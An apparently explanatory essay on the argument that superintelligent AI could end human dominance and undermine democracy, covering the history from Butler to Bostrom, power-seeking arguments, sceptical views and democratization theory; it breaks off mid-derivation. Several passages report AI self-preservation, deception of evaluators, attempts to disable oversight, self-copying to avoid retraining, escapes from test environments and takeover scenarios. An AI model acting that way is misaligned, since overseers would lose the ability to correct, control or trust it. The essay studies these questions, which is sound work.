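# AI as a threat to human dominance: the argument, what it means for democracy, and public opinion

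## The claim and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) now refers both to the attempt to build machines that reason, plan and learn and to the machines themselves. Since the nineteenth century, writers have argued that such machines could end human control over what happens on Earth. The argument today is that humans control the world because they are its most intelligent inhabitants, that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and that self-government will then lose its basis because ordinary people will no longer have the abilities it depends on.

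Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. A reader may accept that intelligence put humans in charge but doubt that machines will overtake them, or may expect very intelligent machines but think that people will keep control of them. Democracy could collapse while humans stay in charge, since a small group with obedient machines could rule everyone else. Different people proposed the three steps, decades apart, and the step about democracy came late.

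### What the terms mean

The human *intelligence advantage* is humans' superiority over every other species and every machine in reasoning, planning and learning. *Human dominance* is humans' collective ability to decide what happens to the world. The term leaves open how humans divide power among themselves, so a planet ruled by one human dictator would still be under human dominance.

The two usual milestones for machines are *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence*, which is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all of them. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), two management scholars in Tunisia, complain that writers often use these words interchangeably. They define AGI more strictly, as AI that can do any cognitive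 task a human can, so a forecast that comes true under one definition may be years off under another.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years. A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI can do that far exceeds the previous trend. Jumps and fast takeoff are different, though people tend to treat them as the same thing. A steep trend could carry AI through takeoff in months without a jump, and a jump can happen in systems far below human level.

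*Democracy*, in a minimal sense, is rule by officials whom citizens can choose, question and remove. This definition leaves out much of what people hope for from democracy, such as equality or wise policy, but it gives a test that is fairly easy to apply. An AI that no election could remove would fail the test, even if it governed well. Elected ministers who took all their advice from AI would formally pass, but citizens could hardly question a decision that neither they nor the ministers understood.

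*Bargaining power* is what people can withhold from rulers, such as work, taxes, military service and obedience. *Legitimacy* is the right to rule, as distinct from skill at ruling. A superintelligence might run a treasury better than any minister without having the right to do so.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

When people talk of AI "taking over", they may have any of four quite different outcomes in mind.

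| Outcome | What happens | Do people survive? | Does anyone choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | No | Not necessarily |
| Loss of control | Humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems against those systems' actions | Perhaps | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Human influence declines slowly as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, with no takeover | Yes | People make many small choices, none of them for the end result |
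| Handover | Humans deliberately transfer lasting authority over society to AI | Yes | Yes |

A remedy for one of these threats may be useless against another. A working off switch protects people from loss of control but does little about gradual disempowerment, in which there may be no particular machine that anyone wants to switch off. Extinction does not require superintelligence, since people could kill everyone with a weapon that a much weaker AI helped them make.

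One outcome can also turn into another. If voters approve a handover, later change their minds, and the machines stop them from taking authority back, the handover has become a loss of control. Democracy in the minimal sense does not survive any of the four outcomes, although under gradual disempowerment elections might continue for years after the winners had stopped deciding anything.

### From Butler to Vinge

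On 13 June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that applied evolution to machinery. *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kingdom of life, which had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals or plants had. Butler asked what creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it themselves. They were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. The letter already contains the first two steps of the modern argument, that intellect made humans supreme and that machines were acquiring something that would do the same for them.

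Butler expected machines to keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs, not to massacre them. Humans would probably live better than in their wild state, because machines would need people to feed, mend and above all reproduce them. He saw that this protection would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that people had every interest in giving them that ability. He also described more men each day spending their lives tending machines, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment than to a revolt. He finished by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this was a joke, and he later reused the idea in a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872). Even so, his point about machines needing people deserves a serious answer, because it implies that human safety depends on that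 need.

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up Butler's idea in two 1951 radio talks, which *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. In one, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats could in theory overtake humans too, but that nobody expected this for millions of years. He thought that machines, if they overtook humans at all, would almost certainly do so within a millennium.

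In the other talk, Turing gave reasons to expect change to be quick once it began. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage people "should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Later writers have combined the two talks. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on more recent warnings, puts the forecast about the next millennium directly before the line about control. This makes it look as if Turing had dated a takeover, but his original sentence about control gives no date.

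Gonçalves reads Turing's talks as satire of intellectuals who guarded their own power. On this reading, Turing hoped that learning machines would outdo them and spread power more widely. The target is plausible, because Turing did predict great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. The hope of spreading power is more of a reconstruction, but if it is right, one of the first political uses of the idea was the opposite of today's.

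Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed the argument by showing that people could lose control of machines less intelligent than themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) answered critics who had dismissed Butler on the ground that machines produce only what people put into them. He pointed out that checkers programs could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. The deeper problem was speed, because someone who could understand a machine's actions given enough time might do so only after the damage was done.

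Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before discovering that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a graver example, a machine that learned to fight from war games wins a real war on points at the cost of national survival. People who cannot step in quickly therefore need to be sure, before they start a machine, that they have given it the purpose they really want.

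Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. He argued that owners want slaves who are intelligent enough to help and subservient enough to obey, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he thought, must often have steered a duller Roman master. This argument is weaker than the one from speed, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and the comparison works only if machines come to have something similar.

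I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed how machines might pull far ahead of humans. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the matter.

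Later writers cite the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument. The argument works only if improvements do not become so much harder to find that the process stalls, an assumption Good did not defend when stating it.

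Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the modern worry is about whether that condition would hold. Good himself opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought someone would probably build one before the end of the century, but nobody did.

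Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, dropped Good's proviso. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that Good's machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 and wrote that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

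Vinge argued that the usual safeguards would fail. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Legal bans would ensure that someone else built the machine first, because its economic and military advantages were so large. The last two arguments concern competition among people, so they would hold even if the machines had no ambitions.

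### Democracy enters late

Early discussion of computers and politics mostly left out voters. On 28 December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*, under a title that referred to a "governing machine". Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article, that hardly any real computers existed at the time. Dubarle imagined a world run entirely on calculation, which accepted deliberate injustice in exchange for the statistical happiness of the masses. He was not sure this would be entirely bad, and wrote that the machine might replace the inadequate politics of the day "for better or worse, who knows?", in the English wording given in *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*.

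In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was more optimistic. He predicted that machines would make useful political and economic suggestions, which would be needed because the machines would themselves have caused unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit and connect themselves into a single machine, "a possible route to world government". He did not discuss how people could vote the machine out. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

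The third step appears in Vinge's essay only in asides. He borrowed one from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who suggested that with technology that powerful, governments might decide they no longer need citizens. This joke about extinction contains the idea of lost bargaining power. Another aside concerns software for making teams work better, which in a political setting would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". In a slightly revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) added a danger from other humans, writing that machines which boost the intelligence of individual people would create "a rather sinister elite".

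*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, a short essay by Hibbard (2005), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, contains all three steps. Hibbard argues that intelligence is the ultimate source of power. It explains why humans rather than any other species rule the world, and power among humans depends on products of intelligence such as weapons, organization and persuasion. Machines much more intelligent than people could therefore overturn power relations in society. They could do every job better and more cheaply. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine might know everyone, which would give it great power to predict and manipulate politics.

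Hibbard traces the long trend toward equal rights, including the end of slavery in most places and the replacement of monarchies by democracies, to two features of human nature: people are roughly equal in intelligence, and they have social values such as sympathy and a sense of obligation. Superintelligent machines would end the rough equality in intelligence. But that equality cannot fully explain the trend, because people were presumably about as equal in intelligence under slavery and absolute monarchy as they are now. Something else must have changed for democracy to spread. In arguments from bargaining power, the proposed cause is a change in what rulers need from the people they rule.

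Hibbard's conclusion was also milder than the claim that democracy will fail. He thought machine rule was more likely to benefit a human elite than the machines themselves, and he called for a broad public movement to regulate the motives that designers give machines. He was hopeful about this because he expected such machines to appear first in the most technically advanced countries, which were democracies.

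### Bostrom, Hinton and the present

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these scattered essays into a systematic argument. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane trace its central idea to Good, whose "ultraintelligence" Bostrom renamed. Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The social skills matter for politics because a machine that had them could persuade and negotiate. Bostrom compared the future position of humans to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The book is about human survival and the control of machines, and elections play little part in it. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists gave a similar warning in the press. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last,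 as *Mocking AI Panic* recounts.

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind current AI, helped make the technology possible. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about its dangers. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were decades away, but no longer did. Part of his reason was that many copies of a digital model can share what each has learned almost instantly, which people cannot do. Turing had imagined machines sharpening one another's wits in much the same way. Hinton also observed that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. Little of this was new, but Hinton's role in developing the technology gave it a different kind of authority. Public warnings and campaigns multiplied from 2023 on.

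The AI that writes text and makes images no longer fits the description El Louadi and Ben Romdhane gave it in 2025, when they classed it as narrow, meaning good at particular tasks but lacking versatility. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some famous open problems in mathematics, and more than a billion people use it. Part of what Good described is under way, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. No system yet clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but developers are getting closer to building one, and their methods for aligning and monitoring AI remain imperfect.

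## Whether greater intelligence brings control over humans

Even if developers do build superintelligence, humans will not necessarily lose control to it. To reach that conclusion takes an argument with four premises:

1. Humans control other species through their greater intelligence.
2. AI will exceed humans in the abilities that gave them this control.
3. A more capable agent with goals of its own can override humans.
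4. Nothing else reliably restrains such an agent.

An agent here is anything, conscious or not, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. If all four premises hold, human dominance lasts only as long as it does not interfere with the machines' goals. The third premise is only about what an agent can do. A machine able to override people might never do it, so predicting that it will requires a further claim about its goals.

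### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Like Bostrom, he compares humans' future position to that of gorillas, whose strength has not protected them from people. The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, some ten million years ago. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

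People cleared gorilla habitat to get timber, farmland and minerals, not to subdue the gorillas. A conflict over resources and a large gap in ability can therefore be enough for one side to lose control, even without hostility.

Human control over other species is only one case, however, and that control is patchy. It is nearly complete over large animals that breed slowly, much weaker over rats, and weaker still over the malaria parasite, which has no intelligence at all. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. Large numbers and fast breeding evidently protect a species even against a far more intelligent one. Humans are large and breed slowly, so this offers them little protection against AI, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a program in minutes.

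A more hopeful difference is that people decide how to build AI, whereas gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved. Russell proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their trying to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. This works in simple mathematical models, but developers do not build the leading AI systems this way.

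### Intelligence or accumulated culture

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, attributes human success mainly to knowledge that people learn from one another and pass down, rather than to individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, on the land of the Yandruwandha people. They ate the nardoo fern, a local staple, but probably skipped some of the preparation steps that make it safe. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but lacked what generations of Yandruwandha had learned. Henrich calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". Larger and better-connected populations can invent and remember more.

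The archaeological record gives this some support. According to Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?*, tools and artifacts suggest that people began to behave like modern humans only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, thousands of generations after they came to look modern. Experts disagree about why. If brains had changed little, larger and better connected groups may partly explain the delay.

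This is a good objection to the idea that a single isolated machine could outthink the world, but it is much weaker against AI as companies run it. They run many copies of a model at once, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training, including a large share of what humans have written. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent AGI, expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to form groups that are larger and more effective than any human group. If humans owe their position to numbers and shared learning, AI could have more of both. The first premise would then be about collective intelligence, and the rest of the argument would still hold.

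Copies of an AI system have a weakness compared with a group of people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. People who disagreed with their neighbors and tried something else have contributed a lot to human culture.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that humans get it from technology. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. In their view, AI is another technology that adds to human power, and it is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it.

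How much control people keep when AI helps them depends on how much they still contribute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. If many turn out to be, people with AI to help them will approve whatever it recommends.

### Clever people and clever species

Another common objection is that the most intelligent people do not rule. Heads of government are seldom their countries' best scientists, and many brilliant people have little power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told *TIME* in 2024 that the most intelligent humans do not even want to dominate others.

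The usual reply is that differences between species are far larger than differences within one. The most and least intelligent people have the same kind of brain, live about as long as each other and need sleep. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. Because people are nearly equal, an intelligent person who wants to rule needs many others to cooperate. The difference between gorillas and humans is so large that even the most intelligent gorilla cannot take part in a negotiation over its own forest.

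The reply works for AI that is far beyond humans. AI only slightly better than the best humans would be more like clever people, except that there would be so many copies of it. Pillay (2025) reports in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI by 2030 to resemble a new country of highly intelligent people. Such a country would have a great deal of power, even though a single genius may have little.

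Humans have also overthrown large states without being more intelligent than the people they defeated. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards had steel and horses, they soon found local allies, and the empire was just emerging from a civil war. This supports the third premise, since a small force with a large advantage overrode a large society. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the advantage lay in technology and circumstances.

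### The abilities that matter

Progress toward the second premise is the easiest to measure. Williams (2026), who is broadly sympathetic to sceptics about superintelligence, collects some of the evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The length of software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time, measured by how many hours they take skilled humans, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, and a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

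Humans gained control over other animals by making weapons, hunting in groups, planning ahead and teaching their children. To override people, a machine would need to be good at strategy, persuasion and running large organizations. Finding security flaws is fairly close to these abilities, but mathematics is further away. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can fail many times in private and keep the one attempt that works. An AI system attempting a political maneuver would usually get one try, in public, against opponents who respond.

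Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance limits performance in both areas and that skilled humans are already close to that limit.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that nothing in human evolution selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had meant people with training, polling data and software, not unaided brains, and that they expect AI will often improve the human side too. That clears up a misunderstanding, but it also makes the forecasting prediction harder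 to refute, because if AI supplies more of the human team's skill, it becomes unclear whether people or AI forecast better.

Reliability is a stronger reason to doubt that greater intelligence would give AI control over humans. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind (described in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The trend in task length tracks tasks that AI completes only half the time. An AI that failed in half its attempts to gain power would give people plenty of warning, provided that the first failures were small.

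Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their view of what agents can do somewhat. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues pointed out that Google's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and that the company had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that there is growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with almost no human help and without getting stuck.

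### Why power is useful for most goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear AI confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, whatever that end is. He argues that intelligence and ambition go together in humans because human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is a competitive process, and that machines did not develop this way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similar argument.

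Bostrom agrees that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But he thinks a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps achieve other goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had already made this case with the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot would resist people who tried to switch it off, since it could then win no games, and it would try to get more computing power to play better. Russell makes the same point about self-preservation with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed intermediate goals that would help a machine achieve a very wide range of final goals: staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

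A simple example shows why the claim covers *most* goals. A machine can bring about any of ten outcomes, one of which is letting people switch it off. Its goal is chosen at random, so each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. In nine cases out of ten, the machine does better by staying on. With *n* outcomes besides shutdown, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which gets closer to 1 as the machine gains options. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

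The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI's goals are chosen at random. Developers train AI to be helpful and to accept correction, so they are aiming for the tenth case. The arithmetic shows that this case is rare among possible goals, but not how often training will fail to produce it. The argument also assumes a machine that plans toward a final outcome and gives no weight to how it gets there, which may be a poor description of many AI systems.

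Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence does not bring a wish to rule, but the argument depends instead on whether training produces systems that pursue long-term goals with little regard for limits. Only experiments can show whether it does. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre reports that AI systems under evaluation have, "in appropriate circumstances", deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behavior, so the results show that it can happen, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

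Aguirre also compares AI to corporations, which seek political influence to weaken regulation, although their purpose is profit. The comparison fairly illustrates how an ordinary goal leads to a pursuit of power. But most corporations obey most laws most of the time, because someone can fine them or shut them down.

### Decisive strategic advantage

To take over outright, a machine would need what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Superintelligence* defines this as technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. Whether one project could get it depends partly on its lead over its rivals and partly on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. A six-month lead means little if progress is slow, but it could be decisive if takeoff happens within six months.

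It is less clear what the advantage would consist of. Aguirre suggests it could be new weapons, cyberattacks, extraordinary persuasion, or enough wealth to buy rival companies or countries. He puts more weight on how others would react. A government that saw a rival close to such power would have strong reason to steal or destroy the technology, and several of these governments have nuclear weapons. An easy victory therefore looks less likely than the phrase suggests, and war looks more likely.

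The advantage could also belong to a government or company with an obedient superintelligence. The third premise doesn't require a single winner, either. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2025 that the best way to keep AI under control is to spread it fairly equally, Pillay reports. This might stop any one system or owner from dominating, but millions of AI systems with different owners could still collectively take over most of the decisions that people now make.

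### How people grant access

An AI in a data center has no body. It depends on people to supply electricity, chips, money and passwords and to do what it asks, and they can refuse. Butler's machines depended on people in much the same way.

Others reply that people give AI resources and access because it is useful. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions, and a military commander whose enemy does the same. Neither can compete without it. The AI's advice keeps proving good, until the human's job is just to click "yes, go ahead". Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They write that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed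 to foresee executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and asks how such a technology could be "normal".

But people can withdraw what they have delegated, at least for a while. A bank can cancel a trader's access in a minute, but it is much harder for a country to switch off its power grid. Aguirre thinks AI will end up as hard to turn off as the internet. If so, people would lose control through delegation once withdrawing access did more harm than they could bear, and there would be no obvious moment when this happened.

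### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed case against the fourth premise. They consider AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they distinguish two steps in the loss of control. Growing capability first gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence, they say, have given up on preventing the first step and try to prevent the second through *alignment*, which means making AI act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into preventing the first step, so that capable systems never acquire dangerous amounts of power.

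Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that adoption is slow. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations then have to change around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that tried a newer tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing itself.

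In a study from August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and AI use has grown a great deal since.

The other part of the argument is that engineers already have many ways to limit a system they do not fully trust. They can give it access only to what a task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. Organizations also test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed the store, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market helps too. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and became the leader, while Uber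 had to sell its lax self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act.

Others also expect existing institutions to withstand AI. Pillay reports that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, thinks the law will be the main constraint on powerful AI. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers who assume AGI will magically dissolve human institutions.

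The slow-adoption argument is strongest for hospitals, courts, airlines and banks, where regulators are strong and mistakes are easy to see. It is weaker elsewhere, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge some of the gaps. They leave military AI out of their analysis. In May 2026 they also replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and accepted their account of jobs but not their account of danger. They stressed that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers no protection from misuse. They call instead for *resilience*, meaning defenses spread across society, and warn that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. They still oppose trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, partly because rivals can match the best systems within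 months.

AI companies are another gap, because they use their own newest models before anyone else does and few regulators oversee that use. AI agents also escaped from test environments in 2026. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and acknowledged in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. It now looks closer than they thought. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organization that tests AI, which found that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important limits lie outside the machine, in laws, access rights and the time it takes to run real-world experiments, so a better design cannot remove them. That is plausible for laws and experiments, but less so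 for access rights, which are enforced by software that a very capable hacker might bypass.

Testing in stages has a similar weakness. It catches a system that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, but it might miss one that behaves well until it has real power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can detect it by looking inside a model and by using other AI. The two sides disagree about how well this works against a system more capable than its testers. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Pillay it was odd to believe that AI could find solutions nobody had thought of but could not escape human controls.

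Slow adoption also gives people time, but it doesn't determine how they will use it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Williams similarly thinks that the sceptics' best arguments challenge the speed and scale of change but not its direction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that decades of adjustment let societies control earlier technologies. It is reasonable to hope for the same with AI if people use the time to build controls.

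### What would count against the premises

All four premises make claims about the world, so evidence can count against each of them.

| Premise | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Humans control other species through intelligence | Evidence that the advantage came from something AI cannot have. Culture is not enough, because AI can learn it and share it. |
| AI will exceed humans in the abilities that gave control | AI stays below skilled human teams for years at strategy, persuasion and running organizations, even while it improves at mathematics and code. |
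| A more capable agent with its own goals can override humans | In realistic contests, people with ordinary tools keep containing AI that is clearly more capable than they are. |
| Nothing else reliably restrains it | Access limits, audits and laws hold under heavy competition, including in armed forces and inside AI companies. |

Omohundro and Bostrom's claim about the usefulness of power needs its own test. It would look much less important in practice if AI systems became much more capable and worked toward distant goals, but showed no growing tendency to gather resources or resist shutdown.

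The fourth premise is the hardest to test safely. A safeguard that worked against every system would refute it, but success against today's AI is weak evidence that a safeguard would work against more capable AI, and by the time one failed decisively, it might be too late to learn from the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They argue that the true risk from AI may likewise be zero, and that research could establish this. However, the asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it, whereas more capable AI systems keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.

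## What democracy loses if rulers no longer need people

Democracy could end even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Elections decide who governs only because the losers, and people who would rather not hold elections, accept the result. They accept it partly because they believe in democracy, and partly because it is hard to govern against the population's will when workers can strike, people can evade taxes, officials can stall and soldiers can refuse to fire.

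AI could weaken democracy in three ways. Ordinary people could lose their bargaining power when machines do their work. A small group could gain control of AI capable enough to replace the many helpers every ruler now needs. And public decisions could become too fast or too complex for voters, courts and legislatures to check. These could combine, and not all of them depend on superintelligence.

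### Why elites share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson attribute the spread of equal rights to the threat of revolt. This is a better explanation than Hibbard's, which is that people are roughly equal in intelligence, because his does not explain why rights spread when they did. In *Our Argument* (2006), a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson divide society into an elite and a larger group of citizens who want different policies from the elite. The elite is often the rich, but in apartheid South Africa it was white people, and in Argentina it was at times the army. They distinguish *de facto* power, which a group has because it can use force, from *de jure* power, which it gets from institutions such as elections.

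In this theory, people want democracy mainly for the material benefits it brings them, and elites resist it because they would have to pay for those benefits. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, who campaigned for the vote in Britain, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question".

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Theory of Political Transitions* that an elite with all the legal power may give some of it away because the threat of revolt is often temporary. A lost war might bring crowds onto the streets for a few months. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it will have little reason to keep the promise once the crowds have gone home. Giving people the vote makes the promise much harder to break, because they keep their legal power after the threat of revolt has passed.

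The events of 1848 fit this account. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (Naked Capitalism, 2015) recounts that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Rulers who had just seen a neighbor fall had good reason to be afraid. But ideas also spread across borders, so the timing alone can't show whether fear or ideas mattered more.

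Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the theory explains women's suffrage less well. They link it to women's entry into the workforce, which suggests that economic leverage can matter even without any prospect of revolution.

### When revolt pays

Acemoglu (2024), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives a simple mathematical version of the theory. The elite receives a share θ of all income, so the citizens receive 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, they always win and take everything, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of what the economy can produce. That leaves them with 1 − μ. They gain by revolting when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or more simply when

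θ > μ

Most of the time people cannot organize a revolt, which Acemoglu represents by setting μ to 1, so that revolting would gain them nothing. In a crisis μ falls, and if θ is then greater than μ, the elite has to offer something. If revolt would still be fairly costly, the elite can prevent it by sharing income until the crisis ends. If revolt would cost little and crises are rare, people do not trust the payments to continue, so the elite extends the vote instead.

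Real revolts often fail. As an illustration, suppose that a revolt succeeds with probability *q* and that people who fail end up with nothing. On average they can then expect *q*(1 − μ), so revolt pays when

*q*(1 − μ) > 1 − θ

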